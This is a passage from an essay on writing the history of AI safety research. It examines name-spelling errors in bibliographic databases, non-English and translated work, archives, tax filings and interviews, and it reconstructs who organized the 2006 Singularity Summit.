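Sandberg's summary of how existential risk research developed has a more serious omission. It goes from Bostrom's early papers to *Global Catastrophic Risks* and then to more of Bostrom's papers, and it mentions the book's editors only in a footnote. Still, Sandberg names Ćirković in several other places, and the EA Forum's reference entry *anthropic shadow* puts him first. Ćirković therefore isn't an overlooked contributor by the test used for the Atkinses, who, like him, are still in the record but have lost some of their credit.

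### How databases change names

Sandberg's footnotes spell the surname "Ćirković" in three places and "Cirkovic" in three others. Two of the footnotes cite the same book but spell its editor's name differently.

Online records vary more. On December 16, 2015, FHI posted two entries for *Anthropic shadow* on its website. One has question marks where the accented letters should be. The other gives Bostrom as the author and adds his co-authors in brackets. It links to a copy on Bostrom's own site, so someone probably copied the entry from his publication list, where his name would come first. PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers, shows profiles for only two of the three authors in its record of the paper.

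| Where the paper appears | Authors as printed |
|---|---|
| The journal | Ćirković, Sandberg, Bostrom |
| Sandberg's main text | Bostrom, Ćirković, Sandberg |
| Sandberg's footnote | Ćirković, Sandberg, Bostrom |
| FHI's website, one entry | ?irkovi?, Sandberg, Bostrom |
| FHI's website, other entry | Bostrom "w/ Milan Cirkovic and Anders Sandberg" |
| PhilArchive, author profiles | Cirkovic, Bostrom |

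Bibliographic databases often drop accents from authors' names. Demetrescu, Ribichini and Schaerf (2018), in *Accuracy of Author Names in Bibliographic Data Sources*, checked how four databases recorded authors from a large university in Rome. Names were at least 97% accurate overall. But when a surname had an accent or similar mark, Web of Science and Scopus, which universities often use to evaluate researchers, dropped it 97% and 95% of the time. PubMed dropped 9% of the marks. Crossref dropped 19% and garbled another 4%, turning "Spanò" into something like "Span@". The study didn't test whether these errors caused databases to miss citations.

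A dropped accent is fairly easy to repair. The research index OpenAlex now returns the same number of results whether or not a user types the accents. A question mark in place of a letter is worse, because it could stand for any letter, and "?irkovi?" won't appear under C in an alphabetical list.

Some authors avoid the problem by simplifying their names. Bostrom, who is Swedish, was born Niklas Boström. Demetrescu and colleagues cite earlier researchers who suspected that Spanish scientists drop or hyphenate their second surname for the same reason.

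Languages with non-Latin scripts cause further problems. *Peculiarities of gender disambiguation and ordering of non-English authors' names* (2022) describes one Ukrainian economist whose papers appear under six versions of her name, including some in Latin letters and one that mixes Latin and Cyrillic. The study found such cases too difficult to sort out entirely by software.

Chinese names have the opposite problem, because different names become identical in Latin letters. "Wang Wei" can stand for at least three names that are written differently in Chinese. She, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I*, collected 65,241 papers from Chinese physics journals and found 81,177 distinct author names, but only 68,601 after converting them to Latin letters. They wrote software to tell authors apart by their co-authors, employers, topics and citations, and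 it did about equally well with either script on 80 test pairs. But both names in every test pair had the same Chinese characters, so the test couldn't measure how often the software confuses people whose names match only in Latin letters.

These errors could distort a count of AI safety's contributors. Roytburg and Miller, for example, dropped every author with only one paper from their network. Unless the database had linked the spellings, someone with one paper as "Ćirković" and another as "Cirkovic" would appear as two authors with one paper each, and the rule would remove both. The database could also merge two people named Wang Wei, each with one paper, into a single author, whom the rule would keep.

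Filipi Matutinović (2024), in *Citation Analysis for Five Serbian Authors in Web of Science*, found that citation counts for five Serbian scientists differed greatly between databases. Web of Science, which Serbia used officially, gave the least relevant results for computer science. The cause may be which journals each database covers rather than how it spells names.

### Work in Chinese, Japanese and French

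The most detailed history of AI safety in China, *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), is in English. It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, and traces concern about catastrophic risks to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. In 2021 a government advisory body chaired by Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control.

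Xue and others later built the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) and launched it in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, and its main job is to represent China in international discussions.

Singer and colleagues profile four people who helped build CnAISDA: Xue, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former diplomat Fu Ying, and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All four are eminent, so this is a founder-centered account too, although its subject is new to most English-speaking readers. Singer and colleagues think that one member institution, a research center under the industry ministry, may be there to provide coordination and support, but they name nobody who does that work. CnAISDA's website doesn't mention Fu Ying, even though she wrote a newspaper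 article about the organization's launch.

Much of what English-speaking readers know about this work comes from Concordia AI. Ng's *AI Policy in China* describes it as a Beijing-based social enterprise, and Singer and colleagues credit it with beginning to convene safety discussions in China. It announced an early report, in English, in the forum post *new report on the state of ai safety in china*, and published its latest in July 2026. The group's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, credits its regular briefings to Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad. At the end of 2024, the group's database listed more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations of AI systems. Kwan Yee Ng, who works at Concordia AI, was on the writing team of the first International AI Safety Report, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names Ng again.

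Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI over the previous six months. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial portion of them. The count is more than two years old, and comparing it with other countries would be difficult. Country counts usually go by an author's employer, so a Chinese researcher working in California counts as American. Counts that also rely on English keywords include a Beijing laboratory's conference paper but miss an article in a Chinese journal.

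Sandberg's history of FHI mentions China only for a 2018 report on the country's AI capabilities and its competition with the United States. Japan appears mainly in a picture of an April 2015 article about existential risk research in the newspaper *Nikkei*. According to the caption, the article refers to FHI and has a diagram based on Sandberg's sketch, but the caption gives neither the headline nor the writer's name. An English-speaking historian would struggle to find out who in Japan was explaining the subject to a large readership within a year of *Superintelligence*. Later Japanese work is easier to trace. The government opened an AI Safety Institute, headed by Akiko Murakami, in February 2024, a year before CnAISDA. The institute publishes guidance in both Japanese and English.

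Lê Nguyên Hoang and El Mahdi El Mhamdi published *Le Fabuleux Chantier* (2019), a French-language book for general readers about making AI "robustly beneficial". Both also publish research in English, so a historian could easily know their names but not know that they wrote one of the earlier popular books on the subject.

### Who the translators are

Commercial publishers usually credit a translator inside the book. Jan-Erik Strasser translated *Superintelligence* into German, Françoise Parot into French and Akira Kurahone into Japanese, presumably all for pay. Short histories credit the book with bringing the argument to a wide readership but leave out the translators, whose versions many of those readers bought.

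Translations of shorter works are less well documented. Sandberg reports that FHI produced "20 reprints and translations" in its first two years, but he doesn't count the translations separately or name any translators. Volunteers translated Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction into Russian, and a 2018 crowdfunding campaign raised the money to print it. The original brought Yudkowsky's institute several of its larger donors, so it would be worth knowing whom the Russian version brought into the field.

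Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is the best-documented translator of Chinese writing on AI into English. His *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, presents a long report backed by the Chinese government. The newsletter is free and relies on voluntary subscriptions, which also pay contributors, according to another issue, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Readers had picked that issue's subject from a list the week before, so their votes help decide which Chinese documents become available in English.

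Singer and colleagues cite one of Ding's translations as a source for the AI principles that Fu Ying helped develop in 2019. Sandberg praises Ding's 2018 report on China but does not mention the translations, which may well have been more useful to later historians.

Institutions give individual translators less credit. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an English version of the 2021 ethical norms. Singer and colleagues' note credits a company, Etcetera Language Group, with the translation and Ben Murphy with editing it. The individual translator remains anonymous, much like the raters who work for AI companies through contractors.

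Translators also make choices that affect what counts as AI safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so Ding writes "safety/security". If a translator chose only "security", a historian searching for "AI safety" could miss the document.

CnAISDA's name also changed in translation. In Chinese it is roughly the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", and Zeng Yi used almost those words on a slide at the United Nations in September 2024. The English name puts safety before development and replaces "network" with "association". Whoever chose it made the body sound more like its foreign counterparts, perhaps deliberately.

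### English as the working language of science

A reasonable objection is that scientists in most countries publish their main results in English, so AI safety's history would be in English even if nobody had neglected other languages. Ćirković wrote in English. Yao, Xue and Zeng have all signed English-language statements on AI risk, and the main training programs teach in English.

The usual histories of AI safety include people whose first language isn't English, such as Bostrom and Sandberg, who are Swedish, and Tallinn, who is Estonian. Bostrom and Sandberg are better known than Ćirković, probably more because they worked at Oxford and he worked in Belgrade than because of language.

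The objection is strongest for the field's origins. If Chinese scientists began to worry about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s, that was almost two decades after the Singularity Institute opened. Singer and colleagues were studying policy, so they could have missed an obscure Chinese essay from 2005, but such an essay would change the explanation of how the field arose only if it had influenced someone.

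English sources are a weaker guide to later developments. The physics papers that She and colleagues collected came from just 20 journals, which shows that a science can have a large literature in another language alongside its English one. Politics depends even more on local languages. In July 2024 China's Communist Party leadership adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. An official in Jiangsu Province then called in the party's newspaper for research on keeping general-purpose models controllable. Singer and colleagues mention the article but don't name the official in their text.

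English sources also give a lopsided picture of China, because organizations such as CnAISDA produce much of their English material for foreigners. During 2024 several Chinese groups seemed to be competing to become the national AI safety institute, and some put up websites claiming the title. Singer and colleagues name Zeng Yi but few of the other people behind these efforts. Any explanation the losing groups gave of what they had hoped to build is probably in Chinese.

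## Archives and oral histories: what survives and how to write a collective account

Even in English, much of AI safety's early history was on websites whose owners have since closed, moved or changed their names. FHI lost the ability to update its site in 2022, two years before the institute closed. To show how FHI's goals had changed, Sandberg relied on eight copies of the site saved between 2005 and 2020 by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that stores web pages.

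The copies are good evidence of what FHI told the public on a particular day. In October 2005 FHI hoped to become "humanity's best effort" at understanding its own prospects, and three years later it promised only "excellent scholarship". But the copies don't show who wrote either version or who argued against it. Sandberg mentions a strategy meeting in 2011 and a later suggestion that FHI should aim to understand the future as well as improve it, but he doesn't name anyone involved.

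Saved staff pages have a similar limit, since they omit any assistant who arrived after one copy was saved and left before the next. FHI's site also couldn't list anyone who joined after 2022, though probably few people did, because the faculty had frozen hiring by then.

### The Singularity Institute's old pages

On December 6, 2012, Singularity University (2012), which teaches business and government leaders about new technology, announced that it was buying the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's brand and the domain singularity.org. Some of the conference material is now on the website of the institute, since renamed MIRI. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists recordings from all seven summits between 2006 and 2012.

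According to the blog post *Is the singularity near?* (2006), audio of every talk at the first summit and slides for most of them were online in July 2006. MIRI's list now has the audio but no slides. Of its 15 recordings from 2006, only Yudkowsky's talk has a transcript, so a historian who searches for text will find MIRI's own researcher more easily than the other speakers.

Other pages survive because somebody quoted them. In April 2006 a reader of the life-extension blog Fight Aging! complained that the institute wanted to hasten the Singularity, the hypothetical point when machines surpass human intelligence. He quoted passages from its website, including one about its mission "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Tyler Emerson, then the institute's director, replied that some of the site was four or five years out of date and that he hoped to update it. The exchange, including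 the quoted passages, is still in the comments on the blog's post *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*.

Mailing lists keep messages under the sender's name, but the sender may not have done the work the message describes. For example, in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) posted the press release for the first summit to the Extropy list, where futurists discussed technology. He also sent it to SL4, a list about the Singularity. The release lists three press contacts, none of them Yudkowsky. Someone who counted messages about the summit would credit him with publicity that other people handled.

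Archived messages can also change. Emerson appears to have sent *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* from an intelligence.org address, but the institute didn't become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute until 2013. Someone apparently replaced the old addresses in the SL4 archive, perhaps to keep the links working. The 2006 press release in the same archive still has Emerson's original address, probably because he spelled it out in words and an automatic replacement missed it. This change is harmless, but a historian who used addresses to date an undated message could be wrong by several years.

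### Tax filings

Large American nonprofits must file a public yearly tax return called Form 990. On it, they must list all current officers, directors and trustees, paid or unpaid. They must also list up to 20 "key employees", who have certain responsibilities and earn more than $150,000, and the five best-paid other employees who earn more than $100,000.

The form will therefore list an unpaid director who attended two meetings but not a conference coordinator who earned $90,000 for a year's work. The thresholds used to be lower. *Schedule A (Form 990 or 990-EZ)* (2006) covered employees who earned more than $50,000 and the best-paid professional contractors who received more than that amount. Even so, few assistants at a small nonprofit would have earned that much.

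The forms for the institute's early years are scattered. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* covers filings from 2010 to 2024. An outsider deciding whether to donate reviewed the earlier ones in *SIAI*, which lists a form for every year from 2002 to 2009. The early forms record grants to Yudkowsky for his research, but they combine most other spending into categories such as contracts and program services, so a payment to someone who ran a registration desk could be included in one of those totals.

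The forms are most useful for checking claims about formal positions and money. They could show, for example, which years the Atkinses sat on the board. They are a poor guide to who did the work, because the staff they name are mostly managers.

### Whom the interviewers asked

Interviews can recover work that nobody wrote down, as long as the interviewer finds the people who did it. Sandberg's oral history of FHI draws on input from colleagues, but he doesn't list them and mostly writes in his own voice, so other historians can't check what each person told him, as they could with recorded interviews.

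Sandberg estimates that when first contracts ran out, usually after two or three years, FHI offered extensions to about 30% of the people it had hired. If that is right, most of the people who worked there left fairly early, and they may be missing from his account. Sandberg stayed from FHI's first years to its last. He thinks the short contracts selected for people who loved the work, which is also a reason to expect a warmer history from those who stayed than from those who left.

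*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) is closer to a conventional interview study. McLean interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 because many of the field's ideas "exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations". He asked them what the first human-level AI would look like, how it could cause a catastrophe, what might prevent one, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made.

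McLean chose interviewees for their seniority, for the variety of their opinions and backgrounds, and for how easily he could reach them. He approached several people at MIRI, but none were available. He considers their absence a serious problem because many of the interviewees criticized MIRI. Choosing by seniority also makes junior staff and people who had left less likely to be included. Since the questions were about strategy, an administrator would have had little reason to describe their job even if McLean had interviewed one.

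McLean didn't intend his study as a history, so these limits on reusing it aren't mistakes. Historians could still borrow a rule from it. When he reports that seven people held a view, he warns that the other ten didn't necessarily disagree, because not every subject came up in every conversation. Similarly, if three former colleagues don't mention an organizer, that is weak evidence that the organizer did little, unless the interviewer asked about that person.

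### Building a collective account

A collective account needs a way of finding people that doesn't start from who is already famous. One method is prosopography, the study of a group through the same facts collected about every member. For the early institutes, it could work like this:

1. Define the group by a rule, such as everyone who worked or volunteered for the Singularity Institute or FHI before 2015.
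2. Collect the same facts about each person: when they arrived, what they did, whether they were paid, who recruited them, when they left and where they went.
3. Note the source of each fact, and leave a visible blank where there is none.
4. Compare the groups. Did administrators come through the same friendships as researchers, for example, and did they stay as long?

The weak point is the first step, because a list of members drawn from surviving documents has the same gaps as the documents. Two separate lists make it possible to estimate how large the gaps are. Suppose old newsletters name 20 people and expense records also name 20, with 10 people on both lists. The newsletters include half of the people in the expense records. If they include half of everyone, their 20 names imply a group of about 40. In general, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ people on the two lists and $m$ on both, the size of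 the group is about

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The two lists contain 30 different people, so about 10 are missing from both, assuming that being on one list doesn't make someone more likely to be on the other. In practice it usually does, since prominent people get into newsletters and also travel at the institute's expense. This increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, so the true number of missing people is probably higher than 10.

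Interviews work better when the historian chooses people by role. For a conference, that means a speaker, an organizer, someone who handled the money and someone who worked at the venue. Interviewers can ask each person who else was there, but they should start with several people who don't know each other, because friends tend to recommend friends. They should also bring old emails or a schedule and ask about particular days. The AI researchers Forsythe studied left out meetings when they described their work in general, and a calendar might have helped them remember more.

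The results can go into a table with a row for each task, such as booking the hall. If nobody remembers who did a task, its row still shows that a contributor is missing, which a list of people can't do.

### The first Singularity Summit

The first Singularity Summit was held in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium on May 13, 2006. Admission was free, and twelve people spoke, including Bostrom on AI and existential risk and Yudkowsky on the "intelligence explosion". The event gave the case for AI safety an unusually large audience for the time. Wikipedia's 2011 article on the institute puts attendance at 1,300. A publicist claimed more than 1,800 filled seats and another 1,000 people on the waiting list, though the higher attendance figure may have been a count of reservations.

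An online encyclopedia says that Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Thiel started the Singularity Summit. Earlier accounts differ. *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), a forum announcement of that year's event, includes a press release that names Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders. Singularity University's 2012 announcement names the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) in one paragraph but only Kurzweil and Thiel in another. MIRI's page, which dates from 2013 or later, credits "MIRI, Ray Kurzweil, and Peter Thiel".

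Every version credits Kurzweil and Thiel, but the third credit goes to Emerson, his employer, Yudkowsky or nobody, depending on the version. Emerson still ran the institute in 2008 and may well have written or approved that release. He left early the next year. Kurzweil co-founded Singularity University and was its chancellor when it bought the summit. Each organization seems to have credited the people it was closest to at the time, and after 2009 Emerson had no organization to credit him.

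Evidence from 2006 supports Emerson's claim to have led the work. Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* quotes a blogger who praised Emerson's team and gave him "major kudos" for leading the effort "in conjunction with Kurzweil". *Is the singularity near?* identifies the blogger as Kurzweil's publicist. She was probably Renee Blodgett, whom the press release lists as the contact for bloggers and the business press. A publicist has reason to praise an event she worked on, but less reason to put someone else ahead of her client.

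When Fight Aging! called the institute the main force behind the summit, Emerson wrote in to say that this was only partly accurate. He said the summit was a Stanford event, organized by the university's Symbolic Systems Program. He also didn't want sole credit for Thiel's involvement, because Thiel had been especially impressed by Yudkowsky's work. His account weakens the case that Emerson was the one who won Thiel over, and gives Yudkowsky a stronger claim to some credit for the summit than his talk alone would.

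Emerson may have been modest, or may have wanted readers to associate the summit with Stanford. The press release lists the Symbolic Systems Program as the host and gives a Stanford web address, but the telephone number for public inquiries is Emerson's, which suggests that both institutions were involved.

The summit's funding is harder to trace. According to a comment on the 2008 announcement, the first summit cost $110,000, all paid by the institute and sponsors. Part of the institute's share probably came from the fundraising drive it finished in February 2006, since Wikipedia's 2011 article lists the summit among the drive's stated uses. Thiel's matching money was only about half of the $200,000 raised, and no version lists any of the other donors among the summit's founders.

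The press release lists six co-sponsors: the institute, Thiel's investment firm Clarium Capital, Kurzweil's website, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, the design studio MINE and the Stanford Transhumanist Association, a student group that Michael Jin and Yonah Berwaldt had started as freshmen in 2004. By 2011, Wikipedia's list omitted the students, the studio and the biotechnology company, and named Thiel himself instead of Clarium. The students may have helped to get a campus hall, or may only have lent their name.

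| Task | Who did it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing the summit | unknown | versions disagree |
| Leading the organization | Emerson, with Kurzweil | publicist, in Fight Aging! |
| Hosting | Symbolic Systems Program | Yudkowsky |
| Choosing the speakers | unknown | none |
| Paying | the institute, its donors and sponsors | *Singularity Summit 2008*, Wikipedia |
| Press | Emerson, Todd Davies of Stanford, Blodgett | Yudkowsky |
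| Moderating | Thiel and Emerson | Yudkowsky |
| Taking photographs | a blogger, Dan Farber, Mike McGrath | Fight Aging! |
| Recording the talks | unknown | audio listed by MIRI |
| Registration, the hall and volunteers | unknown | none |

Smaller jobs left traces in unexpected places. A user called "michaelroyames" posted the online event listing *Singularity Summit at Stanford* on Upcoming. This was presumably Michael Roy Ames, who had set up the institute's Canadian branch in 2004. One speaker, the writer Bill McKibben, appeared from Maine as a life-size 3D image. Somebody must have set up and tested the link, which can't have been easy in 2006, but the press release names only the technology.

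The record is better for 2008 because a speaker thanked the organizers by name. In *Singularity Summit 2008*, a blog post with the same title as the forum announcement, the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha (2008) thanked Tyler Emerson, Susan Fonseca-Klein, Bruce Klein, Jonas Lamis, "Gyale Young" and other volunteers for organizing and running the event. None of the five is in MIRI's list for that year, which consists of talks. "Gyale" may be a misspelling of "Gayle", in which case a search for her correct name would miss the post.

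Some of the gaps in the record for 2006 could still be filled. Davies is still associate director of the Symbolic Systems Program, according to his Stanford page, and could probably explain who first approached the university, what the students did and who booked the auditorium. The institute's 2006 tax return would be less help in identifying contractors, because the institute only had to name those it paid more than $50,000, which was nearly half the cost of the event.

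### What the fuller version explains

The fuller version helps explain how a nonprofit with a handful of staff filled a large hall at a famous university. The summit had a university program as host, a director who worked on the event, a professional publicist, and sponsors who paid so that admission was free. Leaving out the host makes the summit look more like a private project of three men and hides how early the institute found an ally inside a university, even though mainstream scientists mostly ignored its concerns.

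The sponsors' role also helps explain why the summit changed. The 2008 announcement describes the earlier summits as successful with the media but not at raising money. Ticket sales for the second brought in about $50,000, which one commenter guessed didn't cover its costs. For the third, the institute found donors who would give two dollars for every dollar of registration fees. A history that mentions only founders would probably leave this out, although the conference might not have lasted without it.

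The most interesting omission from the short version of the Singularity Summit's history is who chose the speakers. Three days before the first summit, Hibbard (2006) complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that nobody on the program favored government regulation of intelligent machines. He suggested James Hughes, whose absence puzzled him. Hughes spoke at the second summit, though nothing shows that Hibbard's message was the reason. Whoever chose the speakers decided which views about AI risk an audience of more than a thousand would hear, and regulation later became one of the field's main subjects.

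But the short version is right about why people came. Kurzweil had just published a best-selling book on the Singularity, and the press release quotes him first. Probably few people on the waiting list were hoping to see Emerson. The summit continued for four years after he left, so other people could do his job once the event was established. The institute was small, though, so it is doubtful that anyone else would have done it in 2006.

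Yudkowsky's place among the founders is harder to justify. He gave a talk, posted the press release and, according to Emerson, helped attract Thiel. The San Francisco Chronicle quoted him near the top of its preview, which the Center for Genetics and Society has copied. This made him publicly associated with the summit, but it doesn't show that he started it. On the present evidence, Emerson has a better claim as a founder, and the encyclopedia's version should at least include him.

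### The costs of a collective account

A table of tasks can make small contributions look large. The press release gives MINE and the institute equal space, but MINE may only have designed a poster. Interviews make this worse, because if a historian asked five organizers separately how much of the work they had done, their answers would probably add up to more than 100%. The best protection is to record what each person did and how long it took, and to write "unknown" where there is no evidence. The account will be duller than a tribute, and some people will get less recognition than they hoped for.

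Collective accounts can also obscure who was responsible for a failure. Sandberg writes that "we" put too little into university politics, whereas Owen Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter blamed Bostrom. Sandberg may be right that the failure was shared, but "we" includes junior researchers who had no say. McLean's interviewees also criticized the AI safety community as a whole, for supporting the leading AI companies and for ignoring policy. Particular people made those choices, and a history that attributes them to the community holds none of those people responsible.

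Founder-centered accounts have the opposite problem, since a founder can get the blame for someone else's decision. Both kinds of history can avoid these problems by treating decisions as tasks. "Choosing the speakers" belongs in the table for 2006 because whoever chose them should get credit for the program and should also answer Hibbard's complaint.

Loss of privacy is the most serious harm because a historian can't undo it. The 2006 press release is still online with the telephone numbers of three people. A historian may need to know that Emerson's number was also the one for public inquiries, but has no reason to print the number. Jin and Berwaldt presumably agreed to be named as officers of a student club, but that agreement doesn't cover having someone trace their careers twenty years later for a study of the field.

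Prosopography makes this harder because it depends on the same facts about everyone, including people who would prefer to be left out. A historian can ask for permission, publish totals without names, and keep the full list closed for some decades. But totals offer little protection in a field this small. For several months Tanya Singh was FHI's only operations employee, so any figure for "operations staff" in that period would describe her.
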